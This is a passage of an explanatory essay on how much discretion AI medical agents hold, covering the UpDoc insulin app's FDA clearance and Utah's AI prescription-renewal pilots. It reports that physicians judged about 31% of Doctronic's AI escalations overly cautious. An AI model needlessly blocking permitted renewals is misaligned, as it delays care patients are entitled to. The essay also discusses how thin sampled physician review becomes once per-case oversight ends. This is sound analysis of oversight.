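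Researchers could separate errors from discretion by having several doctors independently extract the facts from the same records. If every doctor agreed on an entry, there would be little room for discretion, and a model that recorded something else would probably be wrong. If the doctors disagreed, the model would be choosing between readings that competent people accept. Lu and colleagues had only one reference plan for each patient, so their scores combine errors and discretion.

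MedDEx's designers limited the model's room for discretion in ways that resemble Hart's frozen meanings. Each condition has a fixed set of allowed values, and for some, such as the tumour's cell type, the model may enter "unknown". The stage calculator ignores uncertain descriptions of distant spread, so "possible metastasis" counts as no metastasis, a substantive medical choice made once for every patient. Two AI models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the rule code, which the researchers then checked against the guidelines. The discretion that Bovens and Zouridis attributed to designers can therefore pass partly to AI, though people can inspect the code before anyone uses it.

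An insulin agent built this way, such as UpDoc, has a much easier reading task than an agent following a lung cancer guideline. The sample rule requires three numbers and a yes-or-no answer about symptoms, while a lung cancer guideline requires facts scattered across scans, laboratory reports and surgical notes.

### Asking the questions

Experiments with finished records can't show how an agent would collect the facts. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) studied this in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI*. In 60 simulated cases conducted by text chat, they tested a version of the medical chatbot AMIE that could interview patients but not give them individual medical advice. After each interview, the system drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a plan, and a primary care physician reviewed them and made the decision. For comparison, nurse practitioners,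 physician assistants and other physicians did the interviews under the same restriction.

AMIE's interviews and summaries received better ratings than the clinicians'. The researchers caution that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way and that the study probably underestimates their ability. Even so, the study suggests that an AI agent can take a good history even when it isn't allowed to give advice.

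The restriction covered what AMIE could tell patients, but AMIE could still decide what to ask next, when to stop and what to include in the summary. The study therefore doesn't suggest that an agent restricted in this way has little discretion. Two interviewers could both earn high ratings and still produce different records, because one might ask a follow-up question about a restless night and the other might not. The reviewing physician could reject the proposed plan, but could not easily notice a symptom that AMIE hadn't asked about.

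Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, found that a lot of information can be lost when patients have to volunteer the facts. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used any other sources they chose.

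Missing facts explain part of this gap. One participant with a gallstones scenario told the chatbot about severe stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway, but left out where the pain was. The chatbot suggested indigestion. It could have asked where the pain was, as an agent with a fixed list of questions would have. Participants also sometimes ignored good suggestions, a failure unrelated to the interview. They were acting out a scenario, and real patients might describe their own pain more fully.

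An insulin agent needs far fewer facts than a chatbot that might face any illness, so a short list of compulsory questions could prevent most omissions. To measure the remaining discretion, researchers could use simulated patients with hidden facts, as Yu and colleagues did with customers. Several agents would interview the same patient, and one fixed program would compute a dose from each record. Since the researchers would know what the patient had eaten and felt, they could tell an omission from a defensible judgement about a doubtful symptom. But a simulated patient may be too cooperative. A language model playing a patient might answer "Everything all right?" with a complete list of symptoms, while a tired person would probably just say yes.

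## The FDA's clearance of an AI agent that runs a clinician-set insulin plan

UpDoc, an insulin app from the team behind the Stanford voice trial, may change a patient's dose only by applying a plan that her clinician has set up. The FDA cleared it for sale on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The agency's public decision summary describes what it reviewed, as does a longer summary by the company, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter.

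UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It chose the insulin-dosing system d-Nav for this comparison. The FDA put UpDoc in Class II, for moderate risk, under a regulation written for lung-function calculators that now also covers drug dose calculators.

### Who sets what

The clinician uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm and the glucose targets. They also enter safety protocols for non-emergency high or low glucose. The patient reports her readings, meals, insulin and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, or lets a meter or sensor send the readings. A Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, talks with her, and a Clinical Service computes the dose from the clinician's settings.

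The clinician may have less choice of target than this suggests. According to the company's summary, whichever treatment plan the clinician picks comes with a "fixed target range", such as 80 to 130 mg/dL.

The software also limits how fast the dose can change. It can raise the dose once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's choice, and no single change may exceed 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. Six increases of 20% in a row would still take a patient from 20 units to about 60 in as little as 18 days, so the maximum dose is the more important limit. The software can lower the dose daily, but repeated cuts trigger a review by the clinician, which the sample insulin rule does not require.

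UpDoc handles symptoms more strictly than the sample rule does. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean a different dose or a lock. If she reports one that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells her to seek medical attention. Escalating by default prevents the agent from improvising when a patient mentions a symptom missing from the insulin plan, such as chest pain. It could also lock out a patient over a minor complaint, such as a sore knee, depending on what counts as a symptom.

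### Evidence behind the clearance

The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA's summary contains only the words "Not applicable". The agency relied on software documentation, cybersecurity measures and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. It concluded that both groups could operate the app without errors that would endanger patients. Neither document gives the number of participants or any error rates.

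This seems reasonable for the dose calculation. A tester can run thousands of made-up records through a deterministic program and check every answer, which would reveal more coding errors than a trial with a few dozen patients. The conversation is harder to test this way, because nobody can list everything a patient might say. The comparison with d-Nav doesn't help much here either, because d-Nav gets its readings from a keypad or a meter. The company names conversational data collection and symptom reports as key differences between the two products.

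### Changes the company may make by itself

The clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make certain changes later without a new submission. The FDA's summary mentions six categories of change but lists five, among them new insulins, new languages and new ways to enter data. The category most relevant to discretion covers default values and clinical definitions. Under it, UpDoc may change the default fasting range, the number of readings averaged, the highest maximum dose that a clinician can enter, and the definitions of symptoms, including "hypoglycemia symptoms".

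Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. These requirements would stop the company from using a language model to calculate doses, but doses could still change. Suppose UpDoc ran the sample rule for a patient on 20 units whose fasting readings, from oldest to newest, were 150, 140, 128, 122 and 124.

| Readings averaged | Top of the range | Mean | Next dose |
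|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 130 | 124.7 | 20 units |
| All five | 130 | 132.8 | 22 units |
| Last three | 120 | 124.7 | 22 units |
| All five | 140 | 132.8 | 20 units |

All four versions are deterministic, and there are good arguments for both averages. If readings vary randomly from day to day, the mean of five varies about 23% less than the mean of three, so a single odd morning is less likely to change the dose. But a longer average is slower to reflect a real change. This patient's glucose is falling, perhaps because her dose went up after the second reading. In that case, using the five-reading average would add insulin for a problem the last increase had already fixed. If a patient's glucose were rising, with readings of 118, 120, 128, 134 and 138, using the five-reading average would leave the dose unchanged, while using the three-reading average would raise it.

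Competent clinicians could therefore disagree about the number of readings, and under the change plan the company can set that number for all its patients at once. Bovens and Zouridis found the same shift of discretion to system designers in Dutch student grants, but here a regulator has agreed to it in advance.

How much control clinicians have over a change depends on the setting. They enter the glucose targets, so a new default range should affect only those who accept it. The number of readings isn't listed among the things they enter, and neither FDA document makes clear whether a new number would apply to patients already using the app. UpDoc must announce changes through the portal and the app and update its instructions, but the documents don't mention asking clinicians to agree.

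Changing a symptom definition would have a less obvious effect. If the company removed sweating from the list, a patient who reported a sweaty night would no longer get the plan's response to hypoglycaemia. She should get a lock instead, because sweating would be a symptom outside the plan. But if the agent stopped asking about sweating, or stopped recording it as a symptom, her dose might go up.

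The company has promised to test each change, require a 100% pass rate, and have clinical experts review it. The tests can confirm that the program averages five numbers correctly, but the reviewers have to decide whether it should average five.

### Whether a language model collects the facts

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Both describe voice and chat, which would also fit older speech software such as the Alexa system in the Stanford trial. The claim that UpDoc contains a language model comes from the company, which announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). McGuireWoods, a law firm, reported this as the company's description.

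*The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by another law firm, Steptoe, is more confident. It links the announcement to the December clearance and describes a fixed dosing algorithm with a language model handling the conversation. But MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts could both be right if only the dose calculation counts as regulated. That seems doubtful, since the app's cleared use includes collecting data by voice and text.

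The company's patents offer some support for its claim. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes a March 2025 patent in which a language model fills in "slots", or labelled blanks for facts such as a glucose reading, and a separate clinical algorithm calculates the dose. It also cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc was using several models, including GPT-4. However, the patented design may differ from the product the company sells, and UpDoc has probably replaced GPT-4 since then. In June, Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one.

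So a language model probably turns patients' words into entries in the record, but the FDA's documents don't establish this, and they identify no model, version or prompt. Replacing one model with another isn't among the pre-approved changes in the change plan, so UpDoc would have to assess whether the replacement required a new submission. A new model might affect doses as much as a new definition of symptoms would, since different models interpreted the same indirect remark differently in the experiments with Korean customer-support rules.

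### A wrong fact instead of an invented dose

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, concludes that when a fixed program computes the dose, the riskiest question about the language model becomes "Will the model extract and route the right facts?" rather than whether it will invent a dose.

Extraction means finding the relevant fact in what the patient said. Suppose her last two fasting readings were 126 and 128, and she tells the agent that she got 150 this morning, after some toast. If the agent records 150 as a fasting reading, the mean of the three readings is 134.7 and the sample rule adds 2 units. If it leaves out the 150 and the program uses an earlier reading of 124 instead, the mean is 126 and the dose stays the same.

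Routing means sending the fact to the part of the system that needs it. A patient might say that she woke at four feeling "a bit off". If the agent classifies this as a symptom in her plan, the program may cut her dose. If it classifies it as a symptom outside the plan, the app locks and tells her to get medical attention. If it treats the remark as small talk, the program never receives it and may raise the dose.

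In its summary, UpDoc states that the software does not interpret symptoms and only lets patients log whether they have them. That may well be true if the agent reads out a list and records yes or no. But if patients can describe their night in their own words, the software has to interpret what they say, even if it makes no diagnosis, because it must decide which symptom a phrase like "a bit off" refers to.

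The agent would be making an error if it recorded the 150 as a fasting reading, but it has discretion over how to interpret "a bit off". Innolitics' argument is about risk and covers both cases. It supports the idea that data collection gives discretion back to the agent only to the extent that real conversations contain remarks as unclear as "a bit off".

Many wrong facts would do no harm. In the trauma unit, only about one data-entry error in ten changed an insulin dose. A missed symptom is more serious than a slightly wrong reading because it can turn a dose cut into an increase. Under the sample rule, the two doses would differ by 6 units. With UpDoc's default limit of 20% in either direction, the difference could in principle reach 24 units for a patient on 60 units.

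A patient could still receive a wrong dose, because the agent can also deliver new instructions by voice or chat. If a language model words that message freely, the message could give the dose as 32 units when the program had computed 22. The company could prevent this by having ordinary code insert the number, and patients can check their current instructions in the app, but the FDA documents don't describe how the agent composes its messages. A clinician could also type a maximum dose of 400 instead of 40 when setting up the plan.

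Nobody can rank these risks from the FDA's documents, which give no error rates for them. Innolitics' view is a sensible inference from the design. Reading the entries back to the patient ("128, 150 and no symptoms, is that right?") would catch many extraction mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the agent had skipped a question.

### How regulators grade independence

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. It did so in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

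The paper suggests grading what a device does on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's account, gives four positions on the first scale:

1. Information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for heart disease.
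2. Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Taking an action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Taking an action fully autonomously.

An agent like UpDoc seems to belong in the second position, because it tells the patient how much insulin to take, and the patient decides whether to inject it. One could argue for the third, because prescribing a drug counts as taking an action and each new dose takes effect without the clinician's approval. But the clinician has already prescribed the insulin and the rule for adjusting it. An agent that controlled an insulin pump, or one that issued prescriptions itself, as in Utah's pilots, would fit the third or fourth position better.

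An agent that only gives information can still be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA ranks advice on adjusting basal insulin high on its grid, alongside advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. A reminder to talk to a doctor wouldn't necessarily lower the rank, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

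The practical consequences of a high rank are still unclear. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't matched the grid to its existing device classes or specified the evidence needed for each part.

The first scale is also a poor measure of discretion, because it grades how directly the output leads to treatment, not who chose the treatment. A chatbot that invents an insulin dose and a program that computes one from a clinician's rule are both in the second position, since both direct the patient to take an action.

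An older scale from automation research comes closer. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing and acting, the paper uses ten levels, from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything and ignores people. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 7 it acts and then informs a person.

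UpDoc's level on this scale varies by task and differs between the patient and the clinic. Injecting the insulin is at level 1 because the patient does it herself. Choosing the dose is at about level 4 for the patient, who gets one instruction and can decline it. For the clinic, it is closer to level 7 or 8 (at 8, the computer informs a person only if asked), because the clinician doesn't approve each dose but can look it up in the portal afterwards. Information gathering is highly automated if a sensor sends the readings and the agent decides how to ask about symptoms, and much less so if the patient types everything in.

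Even this scale measures how much people are involved, which isn't the same as discretion. A household thermostat, for example, runs with hardly any human involvement but has no discretion.

Some of the tests in the FDA's paper would provide more direct evidence. Innolitics lists ten areas that the agency might have companies test before a device goes on sale. They include information gathering, such as whether the device asks follow-up questions or stops too early, and whether it gives consistent results when testers repeat or rephrase an input. For an insulin agent, testers could describe the same night of shakiness in twenty different ways, let the agent choose its questions, and compute a dose from each record. If the doses differed, clinicians could read the conversations and judge which records were mistakes and which were acceptable readings of what the patient had said.

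## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

An AI system being piloted in Utah can't change a patient's dose, but it may have more to decide than an insulin agent that changes doses every week. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company with an online health assistant. Patients ask the system to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote, and it either renews the prescription or passes the request to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a January news release, describes the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" on renewals.

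UpDoc has FDA clearance. Doctronic instead works under a state program that suspends certain rules so companies can test new technology. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### What the AI may do

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, although it is labeled a draft. It lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic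 must tell users that they are using generative AI. The FDA's documents about UpDoc do not mention such a requirement.

A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves who she is and photographs the bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
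3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests she was due to have.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal is appropriate, and then renews or escalates.

The last step leaves the most room for judgement. The AI must escalate if a case falls outside the guidelines, if its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. But the agreement doesn't include the thresholds, or a rule for each drug comparable to the sample insulin rule. If Doctronic has written such rules into its software, much of the discretion lies with the software's designers. Otherwise the AI is applying a standard about as open as "clinically appropriate". The doctor who wrote the original prescription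 chose a drug and a dose but didn't set the conditions for renewing them.

Suppose a patient wants 90 more days of glipizide, a sulfonylurea on the list. She mentions that she has been eating less since her husband died. Taking the same dose with less food could cause hypoglycaemia, but she has had no symptoms. One competent doctor might renew the prescription, while another might want to see her first. The sample insulin rule allows three actions, with fairly precise conditions for each. Doctronic's AI mostly has two, renewing and escalating, but the condition for choosing between them is much looser.

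A wrong renewal keeps the patient on a drug she was already taking, which is usually safer than starting her on a wrong new one. The woman whose insulin order continued in a nursing facility was an exception. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a physician.

### How many decisions a doctor checks

The agreement sets out three phases of review:

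| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts differ on whether reviews in the first two phases are counted by drug class or overall. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also counts by group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes 250 refills overall, followed by checks on a 10% sample. The signed text counts patients overall, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published by JAMA Health Forum.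 The head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the count may have changed since the signing.

A count by class would require 2,250 reviews before the AI worked alone in all nine drug classes, compared with 250 under an overall count. It would also guarantee 250 reviews for blood thinners, a class of only five drugs. With an overall count, if 4% of the first 250 patients wanted a blood thinner, physicians would review about ten such cases before phase two.

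The first phase lasted longer than the small number suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, still listed it in phase one after about three months. In July, ABC News reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

Moving to the next phase removes the person who could correct the AI's choice before the patient takes the drug. The AI therefore gains discretion in Dworkin's second weak sense, though it gets no new choices. On the scale in the FDA's discussion paper, the AI goes from acting under supervision to acting autonomously.

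### The spring results

In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew the remaining 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

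The 97% is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one physician approved. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. In 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, the first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22. A fairer check would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

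The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it hadn't asked about, as could the physicians who reviewed AMIE's interviews. The figures are therefore some evidence of how the AI used its records, but very little evidence of how well it made them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state takes this as a good sign, and it does suggest that the AI reads a record about as well as a physician. But it also suggests that renewals require judgement. In roughly two-thirds of the cases that the first physician questioned, the second was content to renew. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, but if both positions were acceptable, the standard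 left discretion to whoever applied it.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests because physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. A looser setting would spare some patients a needless wait, but it would probably also approve some requests that physicians would have been right to stop. The company would be making a medical choice for every patient at once about how much risk to accept for convenience.

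### The October data

The public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic reported to the state, and published later figures in "Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say" on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

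That is at most 26%, far below the 72% from the spring, but the two percentages probably have different denominators. Some requests may have ended before the AI recommended anything, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up, so it doesn't follow that the AI sent three-quarters of its patients to a doctor.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If the reviewers examined nearly 600 renewals, that is about 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the spring. The rate is higher if they examined fewer.

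Doctronic has publicly reported no adverse events. Physicians checked every order until at least July, so some or all of the 13 may never have reached a patient. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. Even after 600 unsupervised renewals without a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be about one in 200. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

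The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had earlier reported that there were no serious safety incidents and that no disagreement between the AI and its supervising clinicians posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, although Doctronic supplied that analysis. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

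Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is an average of at most 67 a month. At that rate, the third phase's review of 5 to 10% of renewals would cover about three to seven a month. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, a monthly sample of five would include no unsafe renewals about nine times out of ten.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Surescripts data can show the AI which drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether Doctronic should also have to obtain the health record kept by the patient's regular provider. That record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and notes from hospital stays. It might show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a specialist stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active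 at the pharmacy. The office calls the health record a "clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data a "fill record".

The interview can recover some of this information, such as a hospital stay, but not a fall in kidney function that nobody has told the patient about. When the system has no independent record, more depends on which questions the AI asks and how it records the answers.

Jaiswal and colleagues made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. They noted that public materials do not show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", a line Nonalgorithmic quotes.

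Spironolactone, a heart drug on Doctronic's list, shows how this could happen. It can raise potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms. Suppose a rule requires escalation when potassium is above 5.5, and a patient's test last month showed 5.9. The patient feels well, and the AI, which has no access to the result, renews her prescription for 90 days. The AI has followed its rules, and better judgement would have helped only if it had led the AI to ask for the result.

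A rule can, however, require escalation when data are missing. Combined with the 5.5 limit, "Escalate unless there is a potassium result from the past three months" would have caught this patient. It would also send many people who have nothing wrong with them to a doctor, so the choice is partly between safety and access.

### The state's reply

The state had answered an earlier form of this objection in its May memorandum. It argued mainly that human renewals often rest on no more information than Doctronic's do. Clinicians covering for colleagues renew queued requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A strict requirement would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary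 routes to a refill don't meet.

The comparison is fair within limits, but the office itself gives good reasons for caution. It concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, and that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her. It also accepts that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. A covering doctor who finds something odd may also be able to open the chart. At best, the reply shows that the AI does no worse than a hurried human, which doesn't establish that its escalation rules would catch the patient with high potassium.

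The office considered three policies:

- **A requirement.** Doctronic could renew only after retrieving the patient's health record or if she agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **No change.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose to encourage patients to share their records rather than requiring them to, largely to preserve access. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate the office cites, and easier renewals might help them most. The office also wanted to learn why patients decline to share their records. It expected a requirement to add only a little safety, because physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one and the drug list already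 excluded the riskiest drugs.

The first of those safeguards is temporary, and an argument that relies on physicians checking every renewal in advance becomes much weaker once they stop.

The office also says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet Doctronic may renew metformin and statins, and the memorandum cites kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a health record. The list includes levothyroxine too, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set with blood tests. The office may have meant drugs that need very frequent tests, such as warfarin and lithium, which are not on the list. But the memorandum calls for blood tests before some renewals, which would be unnecessary if the list excluded every drug for which tests matter.

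### New questions for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to particular drugs, and in spring 2026 the medical board called for the pilot to stop. The medical board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed. The office responded to the objections to particular drugs by proposing much more specific rules for some of them.

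Before every renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about:

- signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, black stools or blood in the urine
- neurological signs that could mean bleeding in the skull
- new use of aspirin or similar painkillers
- recent or planned invasive procedures

Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and have a review twice a year after that. The AI could not release the drug without current laboratory results on file.

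These rules leave the AI much less to decide. It would no longer need to realise that an operation next week matters to someone on apixaban, because the rule requires it to ask and then escalate. It would still have to interpret some answers, since a patient may say that she bruises easily but always has. Ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, was on the original list, but the memorandum doesn't name it among the drugs that need the questions. The AI would therefore skip them if it read the rule literally, but ask them if it followed the rule's purpose.

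For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the office wanted a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90. It also wanted to ban the AI from renewing short courses of steroids and to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the pilot. The changes to the pilot listed in the State of Utah's slides include the removal of one unnamed drug and clearer procedures for certain others.

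### Administrative work or clinical judgement

Doctronic's proposal described renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks", and the state's web page uses similar language. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in the May memorandum that the company is, "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

The office's statement was about liability. Under Doctronic's terms of service, the company could not be held liable for malpractice, its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the other two provisions lifted for renewals in the pilot. Its statement also covers the physicians who review the AI's work in phase one, so it isn't a finding about how much the AI decides by itself.

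Still, it is a better description of the fourth step than "administrative". Someone who only copies a prescription can make a clerical error, but can't be negligent in deciding that the patient should stay on the drug. The Texas standard for standing orders excludes independent medical judgement, so a nurse working under it would need much more specific instructions to do this job.

Anyone examining those judgements will depend on Doctronic's records. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to log every decision point for review, but exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who suspects the AI misunderstood her may therefore have trouble finding out what it recorded.

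### Choosing an acne treatment

Utah extended its experiment with AI prescribing in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots that range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers the companies Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

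Nolla's AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), doctors must still review every case.

Nolla's AI chooses the drug, which Doctronic's never does, and it has no earlier prescription to rely on. The Massachusetts nursing board forbids standing orders that give nurses this kind of choice. But Nolla's mistakes are likely to do less harm, so an AI with more discretion isn't necessarily more dangerous. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient, while a poor choice of acne treatment will usually cause some irritation and waste a few weeks, although some acne drugs are unsuitable in pregnancy.

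A short list limits what the AI can prescribe but doesn't determine which treatment each patient gets. Nolla could add a rule that pairs each type of acne with one treatment, and the AI would then mainly have to classify the acne. Without such a rule, two treatments might suit the same patient equally well, and a reviewing physician would presumably approve either, so a high approval rate wouldn't show how often the AI had a real choice.
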